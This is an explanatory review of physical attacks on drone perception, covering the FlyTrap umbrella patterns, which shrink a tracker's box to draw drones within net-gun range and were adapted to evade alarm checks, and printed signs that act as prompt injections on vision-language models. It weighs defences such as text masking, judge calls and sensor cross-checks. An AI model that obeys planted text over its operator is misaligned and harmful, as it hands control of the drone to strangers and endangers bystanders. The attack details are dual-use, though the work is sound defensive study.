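A following drone uses the size of the tracker's box to estimate distance, so a pattern that shrinks the box can draw the drone closer while the tracker still reports high confidence. Defences built for detectors don't address this directly, because they are designed to prevent missed or false detections. Xie and colleagues, whose FlyTrap study is the most thorough work on such drones, know of no certified defence or adversarial training made for single-object trackers.

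### Box size as a measure of distance

On the drone that Xie and colleagues built for their experiments, the user draws a box around the target on live video. A detector then tightens the box around that person, since users rarely draw accurately on a moving picture. Once tracking starts, the controller ignores boxes with low confidence scores and steers using the position and area of the rest.

A person 1.7 m tall appears 170 pixels tall to the delivery drone's camera from 10 m away. If the tracker reports half the person's true height in the image, a drone that keeps the tracking box at 170 pixels will move in to 5 m.

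The same reasoning gives the stopping distance $d$ for anything the tracker mistakes for the person:

$$d = d_0 \times \frac{s}{S}$$

Here $d_0$ is the original distance, $S$ the person's height and $s$ the height of whatever the tracker boxes. A printed figure 85 cm tall stops the drone at 5 m. The drone comes within 0.5 m only if the tracker ends up boxing something no more than 8.5 cm tall.

### The FlyTrap umbrella

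Earlier attacks on trackers used sheets of paper, television screens or projectors. Paper is hard to see from the air, a screen is awkward to carry, and a projector needs dim light and a flat surface. Xie and colleagues printed their patterns on umbrellas, which are large, fold away until needed and are easy to point at a drone. The attacker holds the umbrella in front of the upper body, or crouches behind it to hide completely.

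They computed the patterns much as other researchers compute patches, but their calculation pushes every box that the tracker proposes toward a small box at the centre of the umbrella. It also raises the confidence scores so that the controller acts on the result.

One pattern computed this way contains a shape that resembles a standing person. The tracker locks on to the shape, and the drone stops once the shape is as large in the image as the person was. To pull the drone closer, the researchers simulated its approach, rendering the umbrella at shorter and shorter distances and requiring a smaller box at each. They call this *progressive distance-pulling*. As the drone approaches, the camera picks out finer parts of the pattern, and the tracker moves to smaller and smaller regions.

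The way a tracker searches also helps the attacker. To save time, it searches only the area around its last box, and that area shrinks with the box, so someone walking past is often outside it. In one video, to which the researchers digitally added the pattern, the box still shrank when a second person passed close to the umbrella.

In simulation, the attack worked about equally well whether the umbrella pointed straight at the drone or up to 10° away, but it was much weaker at 30°.

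### Tests on known trackers

Xie and colleagues attacked four trackers with full knowledge of each. Three are versions of SiamRPN, a fast design, that use different image-processing networks (AlexNet, ResNet and MobileNet). The fourth, MixFormer, is newer and needs more computation.

The researchers first pasted the patterns into recorded video. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay wholly inside the umbrella, was smaller than a set fraction of it and had a high enough confidence score. They averaged the success rate over many settings of the size and confidence limits. Progressive patterns had an average success rate of 53.6%, ranging from 35.6% on SiamRPN with AlexNet to 78.7% on MixFormer.

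For comparison, an umbrella with a photograph of the person being followed scored 36.0%, slightly more than the 33.9% for computed patterns without the progressive step. With a different person in a different place, the photograph scored only 12.6%, while the progressive patterns scored 34.0%. Computed patterns therefore help an attacker most when the attacker does not know in advance whom the drone will follow, or where.

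These scores do not convert directly into distances. The study defines the shrink rate as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, but its proof about distance treats the rate as a ratio of lengths. Halving the area of a box while keeping its shape leaves its sides 71% as long, so a drone that keeps the box's height constant would close from 10 m to 7.1 m, rather than to the 5 m that the proof implies.

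The researchers next tested printed umbrellas with their own drone. For safety, an operator carried the drone toward the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. They repeated this from seven starting distances. The place and the person in these tests both appeared in the training videos. The table combines these results with those from later flights of commercial drones.

| Tracker or drone | Progressive pattern? | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
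|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, carried | No | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, carried | Yes | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, carried | No | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, carried | Yes | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet, carried | No | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet, carried | No | 6–12 m | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |
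| DJI Mini 4 Pro, flown | No | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, flown | No | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1, flown | No | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

A net gun can reach a drone 9 m away, and at 0.5 m an attacker can hit it with the umbrella. The 100% figures for 9 m are weak evidence, because some of the tests began inside that range. The results for 0.5 m are much stronger evidence, because only the progressive patterns achieved them, and they did so from every starting distance. Even so, with seven successes in seven trials, the true success rate could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. Because the drone was carried rather than flown, the tests also left out wind, delay and overshoot, which could help or hinder the attacker in flight.

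### Flights with commercial drones

Xie and colleagues flew each of the three commercial drones ten times, without access to the drones' software. Only one of their umbrellas worked, the human-shaped one computed against the MixFormer tracker without the progressive step. This fits their tests on known trackers, where human-shaped patterns transferred to other models better than progressive ones, with average scores of 13.1% and 4.0%.

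A screen recording from the Mini 4 Pro's controller confirms the cause. The tracking box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella, and the drone flies forward at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s. In a separate demonstration, the researchers caught the drone with a net gun.

The Mini 4 Pro never came within 0.5 m, but this does not show that its safeguards work, because without the progressive step no pattern brought the hand-carried drone that close either. The two smaller drones started only 2 m away, so a box a quarter of the correct height was enough to bring them within 0.5 m, and they flew at the umbrella fast. Xie and colleagues suspect that these drones lack the Mini's checks on the state of the tracker. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the original HoverAir X1 also has no obstacle-avoidance sensors.

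Ten flights give only a rough success rate. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The researchers flew ten control tests with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. Another umbrella, with a similar distribution of brightness, also failed. These controls make it unlikely that the successful umbrella worked merely by covering the person or by being dark or bright. But the researchers report no flights of commercial drones against an umbrella with an ordinary picture of a person. The drones may have followed the successful pattern partly because it looked like a smaller person. If so, training them to resist computed patterns would solve only part of the problem.

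The team told both makers about the weakness before publishing, according to the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2026). DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described because its products are not for military purposes (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026). DJI did not mention a fix in its published reply. HoverAir does not appear to have replied publicly.

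The university points out that someone stalked by drone could use the same umbrella to stop the drone. A maker that hardens its drones also takes away this means of self-defence.

### Checks that FlyTrap can evade

Xie and colleagues tested three existing defences that look for inconsistencies. They also adapted the attack to each, as a well-informed attacker would.

*PercepGuard* uses the shape and movement of the last ten bounding boxes to predict what kind of object they surround, and raises an alarm if the prediction is not a pedestrian. The adapted attack gives the false box the proportions of a person to evade this check.

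*VOGUES* compares the tracker's output with that of a detector, which finds people, and a pose estimator, which locates their limbs and joints. It raises an alarm if the detector's box and the tracker's box overlap too little, or if the pose does not change as a moving person's would. The adapted umbrella must therefore fool three models at once. This requirement lowered the attack's score on MixFormer from 78.7% to 69.4%.

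| Share of cases with an alarm, average of four trackers | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap adapted to the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The attack clearly defeats PercepGuard. Xie and colleagues also count VOGUES as evaded because the adapted umbrella set off fewer alarms than an ordinary one, and they reason that a useful drone has to tolerate ordinary umbrellas. That is fair for a drone that must keep following in the rain, but an alarm rate of 52.4% is still far above the 3.7% for a person without an umbrella. The researchers also had to rebuild VOGUES's pose-checking model because its developers had not released it, so the original might perform differently.

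A drone could use even this weakened alarm if false alarms do little harm. Suppose it stops approaching when at least four of the last ten frames raise an alarm, and that each frame independently raises an alarm at the rate in the table. It would stop in about 0.03% of ten-frame windows with no umbrella, 87% with the adapted umbrella and 98% with an ordinary one. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figures would be less favourable. The adapted attack on MixFormer raised an alarm in only 32.4% of cases, so the drone would stop in about 42% of windows. A camera drone would also stop following users who carry umbrellas in the rain, which is a nuisance but not a danger if the drone hovers and waits.

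*VisionGuard* monitors the drone's own motion for sudden changes. In simulation, FlyTrap did not trigger it at any threshold, even at those where normal following did. The test used only one attacked flight of about 13 seconds and one normal flight. Still, the result is plausible, because a tracking box that shrinks gradually makes the drone speed up smoothly.

### A minimum distance from a separate sensor

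A range sensor can limit the harm even if the attack goes undetected. A laser rangefinder aimed at the centre of the box measures the real distance to the umbrella, whatever its pattern, and the controller keeps the drone from going closer than a fixed minimum. Xie and colleagues did not test such a limit. DroneXL suggests depth sensors as a second source of data for the tracker, but says they are hard to fit into light consumer drones.

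The limit has to allow for braking. At 5 m/s, a drone that can slow down by 4 m/s every second needs 3.1 m to stop, plus another metre if it takes 0.2 seconds to react. To stay 3 m from the person, it must begin braking at about 7 m. A small drone that follows from 2 m and must stay at least 1 m away would have to keep its approach speed below about 2.1 m/s.

The right minimum distance also depends on the threat. A limit of 3 m prevents a collision but leaves the drone well within range of a net gun. A police or security drone could stay more than 9 m away, but that is too far for a small camera drone that films from 2 m.

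Stereo cameras are a riskier range sensor than a laser. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier attack that projects light at a drone's paired cameras to falsify their depth readings and works from about 6 m. An attacker could use the umbrella to draw the drone into that range, then use the projector to stop the drone from keeping its minimum distance. The drone should enforce that distance before it comes within 6 m, or use a sensor that does not rely on images.

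### Limits on how fast the box may shrink

If a person starts 10 m from a hovering drone and walks away at 1.5 m/s, the box shrinks by 13% in the first second. For the box to halve between two frames a thirtieth of a second apart, the person would have to cover 10 m in that time, so a controller can easily reject such a jump.

The limit does not stop an attacker who shrinks the box slowly. A pattern that imitates walking speed could bring the drone from 10 m to 0.5 m in a little over six seconds. FlyTrap can already set a gradual shrink rate, which it used to make the drone's movement look normal. Nobody has shown that a printed umbrella can shrink the box at a set gradual rate in a real flight, and FlyTrap did not test an explicit limit on the box.

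SiamRPN gives lower scores to boxes that differ greatly in size from the original, which may partly explain why the attack scored lower on the SiamRPN trackers than on MixFormer. But the progressive umbrella still brought the drone using the ResNet version of SiamRPN within 0.5 m in all seven carried tests, so a mild penalty on size changes is not enough.

Harmless movements would also exceed a strict limit. Someone who crouches from 1.7 m to 0.9 m shortens the box by 47% within about a second. The problem is worse with vehicles, because a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide loses 60% of its apparent width when it turns from side-on to end-on. Xie and colleagues tested only people, so it is unknown how well a pattern on a vehicle would pull a drone closer. Whether the drone is following a person or a vehicle, it should hold its position when the limit is exceeded and check the range sensor before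 moving forward.

### Checking distance by the viewing angle

A drone without a range sensor can check the box against its height above the target and the angle of its camera. If it flies 5 m above the target and 10 m away in a straight line, the camera points 30° downward, because sin 30° = 5/10. If the umbrella shrinks the box to half its correct height, the box implies a distance of 20 m, at which the camera would point only 14.5° downward. The umbrella does not change the camera's real angle, so the drone can detect the mismatch.

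On many drones, the barometer and camera mount already supply the height and angle, so the check is easy to add. It assumes fairly level ground, so a person walking downhill could cause a false alarm. It is also almost useless for a small drone flying at head height, where the angle stays near zero at any distance. Xie and colleagues did not test this check either. For a drone that follows from well above the ground, it seems a promising addition to a rate limit, since slow shrinking does not get around it.

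### Attacks that make a drone lose or switch its target

A minimum distance does little against other recent attacks, which do not pull the drone closer. *PapMOT* (2025) uses printed patches to disrupt trackers that follow several people at once. These trackers link each person's boxes from one frame to the next, and the patches break those links. A drone that relies on such a tracker could end up following the wrong person at a safe distance. To catch this, the drone could regularly compare the person in the box with the image the user first selected and, if the two no longer match, ask the user for confirmation.

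Some attacks need no printed pattern. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to cause a tracker with a stabilised camera to switch targets. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) attacks drone trackers by digitally altering their input images, which requires access that a person with a printed object does not have.

*Knocked Off Course* (2026) studies what happens when a robot following a target is bumped. In simulation, a bump that turned the robot so the target was out of view cut each model's success by 81% to 95%. The paper reports that further training reduced the problem without a new model design, but it does not test this remedy on a physical robot.

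A drone that loses its target should hover and prompt the user to select the person again, because an automatic search might pick a bystander or a printed figure. If the user doesn't respond, the drone can fly home.

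## Keeping a vision-language model from obeying planted text

A drone that carries a vision-language model can read, so an outsider might mislead it with plain words instead of a computed pattern. A planted sign could order the drone to turn, or falsely state that a roof is clear. Some defences handle orders much better than false statements.

### Why words in view can act as an order

The weakness first showed up in CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that only matches images with captions. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP name the object after the label. In their best-known example, CLIP identified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) repeated the test with the word "bee" on an apple, and CLIP reported a bee with more than 98% confidence.

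Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, and many models are vulnerable to it. *Not What You Asked For* cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when images contained such labels.

A wrong name can become a wrong action when a language model plans from the image. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\; f_t(p)\big)$$

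Here $f_v$ is a vision encoder that turns the image $I$ into lists of numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the operator's written instruction $p$, and $f_l$ is a language model that combines the two to produce the answer $y$. The vision encoder's output keeps most of the information about what a sign says. *Dyslexify* (2025) pasted words onto pictures and trained a simple classifier on the output of CLIP's encoder, which identified the word more than 99% of the time.

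The same language model processes the sign's words and the operator's words, without reliable labels to tell them apart, and its developers trained it to follow instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the operator's keyboard, the radio link or the drone's software, because the camera delivers the text.

Few flying drones seem to use a vision-language model to make decisions today, though nobody appears to have published a count. Burbano and colleagues say only that several commercial flight controllers allow developers to use these models. Tayar and colleagues' indoor drone and OpenFlyV2 are research systems, while Amazon's delivery drones and many military guidance units use simpler vision software such as detectors and trackers.

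### Signs that change a landing, a search or a drive

Burbano and colleagues attacked three systems, each running on GPT-4o or on InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first system chooses a roof for an emergency landing from a picture of an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. The second, CloudTrack, searches for a described object from the air. In this test it looks for a particular police department's patrol car, and the attacker puts words on a civilian car. The third, DriveLM, steers a car by answering questions about six camera views, and the attacker uses a sign to try to replace the correct action with a dangerous one.

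The attacker looks for one sign that works in many views:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t} \,\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the sign's wording and colours, $g$ pastes the sign into image $I_i$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. A second language model proposes short phrases and improves them after each failure. A statistical search then varies the colours of the letters and background and keeps what works. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's internals, but must be able to send it trial images. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

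The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows use pictures that were not used to design the sign.

| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing roof | Simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from the air | Simulated pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
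| Driving | Street photographs, sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on another vehicle | Printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | Printed sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often makes the dangerous choice even without a sign, so the columns without a sign matter. In driving, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. In landing, the model with the sign did about as badly as picking a roof at random.

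Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous flight with a shaking camera and changing light, though in simulation rather than with a real drone. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign present it went to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs.

In the test with the robot car, another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe and gave the wrong order.

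The wording of a sign matters more than its colours. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of pictures, and optimised colours raised this to 72.8%. With poorly chosen words, optimised colours misled it in only 6.3%. A conventional adversarial patch that filled 5.5% of the picture succeeded in only 10% of cases, though against a different model, LLaVA.

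For the robot car's runs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so the comparison doesn't show what a harmless sign would have done. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless note in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They showed three models photographs of a table where a robot arm sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a printed note in view. A friendly note with no instruction never produced an attacker's answer in 270 trials. The 20 hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The content of the notes must therefore have caused the errors.

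### Signs written without knowing the operator's request

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume a less informed attacker, who knows the system's name but never sees the operator's request or the model's replies. A language model generates roughly a hundred candidate texts. The researchers paste each one onto an everyday object in simulated scenes, then keep the text that an open model transcribes most accurately. They use CLIP to choose where to put the object, based on which parts of the scene attract most of the encoder's attention.

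The researchers tested ten models in a simulated city and simulated buildings, where the models answered questions about the scene, planned tasks or chose directions. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases for most combinations of model and task. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 88% to 98% of cases across the tests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 16% to 35%. The researchers then had six of the models steer a camera-equipped ground vehicle with printed text in its path, and the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation trials.

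These rates may be somewhat too high. The study counts a success whenever the reply contains the attacker's target word, even if the reply mentions the word only to reject it. In navigation, the target may also be an ordinary answer such as "stop", which the model might give without the attack. The study shows examples of correct replies without the planted text, but its tables give no rate for those scenes.

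The attack worked much better when the model could read the text easily. On the ground vehicle, the success rate was 81% to 99% at 1 m, depending on the model, and 5% to 36% at 5 m. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint, but their figures support that only up to about 45°. At 60°, the success rate was 3% to 31%.

In the simulated city, attacks on the six models succeeded 72% to 98% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, but at most 8% of the time when it filled 3%. In a frame of a million pixels, a square sign that fills 13% is about 360 pixels wide. To look that large to the delivery drone's camera, the sign would have to be 3.6 m wide from 10 m up and 14 m wide from 40 m. Smaller signs may also work. In the landing pictures of Burbano and colleagues, a square that filled 5.5% of the image covered most of the roof,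 so the signs on that roof cannot have been much larger.

A sign also works better if it addresses the model by name. In a small test with four models, two followed a sign without a name, none followed one with a wrong name, and all four followed one with the right name. An operator can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage by giving the model a private name, but that would not have protected the two models that followed the sign without a name.

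The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, but newer and larger ones are not clearly safer. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on printed texts photographed through smart glasses. Larger models were often easier to mislead. Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer in 67% of cases when the text was 1 m away and in 29% at 2.5 m, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 7% and 5%.

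### Genuine and false signs

The obvious remedy is a drone that ignores all text. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, explain why this can also cause accidents. They call the problem "trust boundary confusion", and the argument runs as follows:

1. Some text in a scene should change what the drone does, even against the operator's instruction. A closure sign on a landing pad may warn of damage that the operator has not heard about.
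2. Anyone can print a sign, and a false sign can copy the words, colours and position of a genuine one.
3. The camera records only what a sign looks like, so a genuine sign and a perfect copy give the model the same information.
4. A rule that considers only the sign must therefore treat both alike. A drone that ignores all text lands on the damaged pad, and a drone that obeys all text goes wherever a stranger's sign sends it.
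5. To tell the two signs apart, the drone needs other information, such as the rest of the scene, its mission plan or a message from someone it can authenticate.

How much this matters depends on whether the drone needs to read. A delivery drone loses little by ignoring signs, because its operator can report closures over an authenticated link. Burbano and colleagues object that authentication requires a known group of trusted people, which a public street or a disaster area does not have. They mention self-driving cars that struggle to understand the people directing traffic around roadworks. A drone searching a disaster area might likewise need to heed a stranger's warning.

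A designer could also let the drone obey text only when doing so makes it more cautious, an option missing from the argument. A false sign marking a roof as safe would then have no effect, while a false closure sign would prevent one delivery, which an attacker could also do by covering the pad.

This rule works well when the drone can always climb away and fly home, but it can fail in an emergency landing, when the drone has to come down somewhere. If an attacker puts a closure sign on the empty roof, a drone that obeys every warning can only land on the crowded one. The software would have to treat the sign as one reason against a roof and give more weight to the people on the other roof.

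### Judging a sign by its surroundings

Chang and colleagues propose a framework that calls the model three times, each time in a different role. As an observer, the model first lists all the text and symbols in the image. As a judge, it then compares the list with the operator's instruction and with safety rules for the task, and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading. Finally, as a planner, it chooses the actions, following the sign instead of the operator's instruction if the text was judged helpful, and otherwise ignoring the sign and following the operator.

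Their emergency-landing case repeats the earlier attack, with a sign on an occupied roof that declares it safe. An unprotected Qwen model chose that roof. With the framework, the judge detected that the sign conflicted with the presence of people on the roof, and the drone chose the other roof. This is a single illustrated case without a success rate, so it shows that the comparison can work but not how often.

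The main tests measured how often a plan moved closer to the instruction in the text than to what the operator wanted. A good system should follow few misleading texts and nearly all helpful ones.

| Model | Misleading text followed, no defence | With framework | Helpful text followed, no defence | With framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
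| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Most of the gain comes from models following helpful text more often. Even without a defence, most models ignored the misleading text in these tests, which was plain lettering in a corner of the picture. They also ignored the helpful text, although most of them could transcribe it. GPT-5 would have disregarded nearly every warning, even though it looks perfectly secure in the first column.

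The framework also made attacks with stronger wording much less successful. The most effective combination of misleading phrases changed GPT-4o's plans in 28.7% of cases without the framework and in 0.7% with it. A simple filter that removed all embedded text blocked every misleading instruction, but also every helpful one.

With the framework, Qwen missed 10% of genuine signs, InternVL 9% and DeepSeek 62%. These were the smallest models tested and are the most likely to fit on a drone's own computer. If a drone encounters 200 genuine signs for every false one, a model that misses 10% of genuine signs will ignore 20 of them for each false sign it could catch. Even GPT-4o, which followed 99% of plainly worded notices, followed only 81% when the text also included a claim that the task was already complete.

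It is uncertain how far these figures apply to drones. Most of the tests, apparently including those in the table, used an agent that edits pictures. The genuine signs in those tests were notices that an image was copyrighted or should stay unchanged. The framework seems to have worked about as well in the study's tests of planning for household robots, but the study did not measure how often a drone recognises a genuine closure sign.

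The observer and the judge are both necessary. With only the observer, Gemini followed misleading text in 36% of cases, up from 5.5%, probably because the list drew the planner's attention to the text. With only the judge, it followed almost no helpful text.

An attacker who knows about the judge could write a sign to deceive it. Chang and colleagues argue that this is harder because the sign must deceive two stages at once, but their main experiments do not test such an attack. They acknowledge that once the observer transcribes a sign, its words reach the judge as ordinary text and can act as a second attack.

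The comparison also needs something in the scene that contradicts the false sign, such as people on a roof that the sign says is empty. An intact-looking pad does not disprove a closure sign, since the fault may be invisible from above. In the framework's general description, the observer lists text and symbols, so a developer should make sure the judge also receives information about people, obstacles and damage.

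The planner's rule for helpful text is also risky for a drone, because one mistake by the judge gives the sign full control. It would be safer to let an accepted sign stop or delay the landing but not change the destination. The delivery drone should also hover while the three calls run. If each call took a second, a drone descending at 1 m per second would drop 3 m before it had a plan.

### Masking text and telling the model to distrust it

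A developer can hide the text before the model receives the image, using optical character recognition (OCR) software to find the lettering and cover it with a plain colour. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with two other measures, using the same 20 hostile notes. One added an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. The other used a separate call in which the model checked the plan against the original command and corrected it if necessary.

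| Share of trials in which the note succeeded | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| All text masked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An instruction to ignore text takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varies by model and by sign. Even with this instruction, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time under one form of the operator's command. The models' written explanations suggest why. They mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so the model had read it and given it priority over the operator's command. A further instruction only gives the model more text to weigh against the note. More detailed commands did not help either. Gemini followed the notes in 41% of trials when the operator spelled out the whole sorting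 rule, compared with 21% for the shortest command, because the detailed command gave the notes a rule to replace.

Masking succeeded in all 5,400 trials, but the trials used only 60 photographs, showing 20 notes in three layouts. The researchers repeated each query ten times with nearly the same result. The notes also lay flat in a fixed place under an overhead camera. A drone sees text that is tilted, blurred or partly hidden, and its OCR software might miss lettering that the vision-language model can still read. The software must also recognize every script the model can read. Ling and colleagues translated their texts into Chinese, French and Spanish, and GPT-4o still followed them in 87% or 88% of cases.

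Masking all text stops the drone from reading genuine signs, so some researchers mask only suspicious text. Ling and colleagues compared strict masking, which covers all text, with loose masking, which covers only listed keywords. Strict masking gave the best protection of the measures they tried. Loose masking let more attacks through because hostile text need not contain a listed keyword.

The smart-glasses study by Li and colleagues replaces the list of keywords with a small language model, which scores each piece of text by how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. The software then blurs any text that scores above a limit. This cut the success rate of attacks meant to make the main model overlook a hazard, such as stairs, from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 88% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call the method a prototype and argue that it affects normal use only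 slightly, but they do not measure how often it blurs a genuine warning. The small model also reads the hostile text, so an attacker could try to word a sign that it rates as harmless.

Burbano and colleagues suggest that the proofs developed for masking defences against adversarial patches might extend to signs. Nobody seems to have tested a defence like PatchCleanser on a drone's language model, and it would be slow because it calls the model dozens of times per image. Like full masking, it would also prevent genuine signs from influencing the model.

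### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Some designs accept only answers from a short list of permitted actions. This prevents a sign from triggering anything else, such as switching off the motors, but the sign can still cause a wrong choice among the permitted actions. Samarakoon and colleagues allowed only three baskets as destinations, and their notes still sent objects to the wrong one. Ling and colleagues' ground vehicle had six permitted actions, and Burbano and colleagues' landing system chose between two roofs.

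How well the list protects the drone therefore depends on the most dangerous action it includes. If the delivery drone's model can choose only between hovering, climbing and flying home, a planted sign can at worst prevent a delivery. Adding "land here" to the list means the sign can cause an accident, unless limits outside the model stop the landing.

Requiring several matching answers in a row, as Tayar and colleagues' indoor drone does, adds little protection against planted text. Repetition removes random errors, but a sign stays in view across frames and may produce the same wrong answer each time.

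A more promising design lets the model describe the scene while ordinary code makes the decision. For an emergency landing, the model might report how many people and obstacles are on each roof, and the code would pick the emptier one. The code would use only those counts, so a sign saying that a roof is safe would not be one of its inputs. The robot-car test offers some support for this design. GPT-4o correctly reported the obstacle and the risk of collision before it gave the wrong order, so code that acted on the report would have stopped the car.

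But planted text can also corrupt the model's description. CloudTrack asked the model only whether a car belonged to a certain police department, and words on a civilian car produced a false "yes" in 91% of GPT-4o's answers. In the smart-glasses study, planted text made several models report no hazard when one was plainly in view. Moving the decision into code mainly protects against planted orders, because the model can still pass false statements to the code as facts.

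A developer can reduce that risk by processing the scene and its signs separately. The model describes people and obstacles from an image in which OCR has masked all the text, or a detector identifies them without a language model. A separate call reads the signs, and the code uses their content only to make the drone more cautious. If the masked image shows people on a roof, no sign can remove them from the count. The drone still responds to a genuine closure sign, and a false one can at most make it wait, ask its operator or prefer another site.

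None of these studies tested this combination. It would fail if the OCR software missed some text, and a false warning could still push a drone in an emergency towards the worse of two roofs. It also needs at least two model calls, or one call and a detector, and the operator must decide in advance which warnings to consider and how much weight to give them. For a delivery drone that never needs to read signs, masking all text and leaving the landing decision to code is simpler and probably safer.

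## Checking the camera against other evidence before acting

Some safeguards work no matter which component a planted cue has misled. Before the drone acts, its software can check what it detected in the camera image against another sensor's readings or against information about the time and place. It can also block any action outside fixed limits, or require a person's approval.

### What another sensor can confirm

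| Sensor | What it measures | Planted cue it can expose | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Heat from surfaces | A printed pattern that hides a person from the colour camera | Whether a marker or sign is genuine |
| Lidar | Distance to many points, by laser | A flat picture that a detector takes for a solid object | What is printed on a surface |
| Radar | Distance and speed, by radio reflection | A wrong distance to a large object | Fine detail |
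| Barometer | Air pressure, and so changes in height | A marker of the wrong size | What is on the ground |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rotation | A sudden false jump in position | Slow errors |

The inertial unit is useful only over short periods because its errors accumulate. A constant error $b$ in acceleration becomes an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ in position after $t$ seconds. If $b$ is 0.05 m/s², the position error is 2.5 cm after one second and 2.5 m after ten. Suppose the delivery drone's marker reader switches from the genuine marker to a copy 3 m away. The calculated position jumps by 3 m between two frames, but the inertial unit doesn't record that movement, so the software can reject the new reading. This check can't detect the copy if it is the only marker the drone ever sees, because the switch never happens.

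A second sensor can also make the drone less safe, depending on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a colour camera and a thermal camera each miss a person in 10% of cases, independently of each other. If the drone stops its descent when either camera detects a person, it misses 1% of people. If it stops only when both detect one, it misses 19%, and an attacker has to fool only one camera. Designers may still require both detections because this causes fewer false alarms.

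Some systems use a neural network to combine sensor readings, while others use fixed rules. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that rules are easier to inspect and make safety measures easier to add. For a landing drone, a rule that lets any sensor stop the descent seems the better choice.

The software need not react to every disagreement. Two sensors may disagree about a tree 30 m away, for example, without affecting the landing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a method by Rabiee and Biswas that compares the plan based on a stereo camera with the plan based on a supervisory sensor.

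### When one object fools two sensors

If a cue fools each of two checks with probability $p$, the chance that it fools both is

$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures. With $p$ at 10%, both checks fail in 1% of cases if the failures are independent, in 3.7% if the correlation is 0.3, and in 10% if the same objects always fool both. Developers cannot learn the right value from ordinary errors, because an attacker searches for the unusual objects that cause both errors at once.

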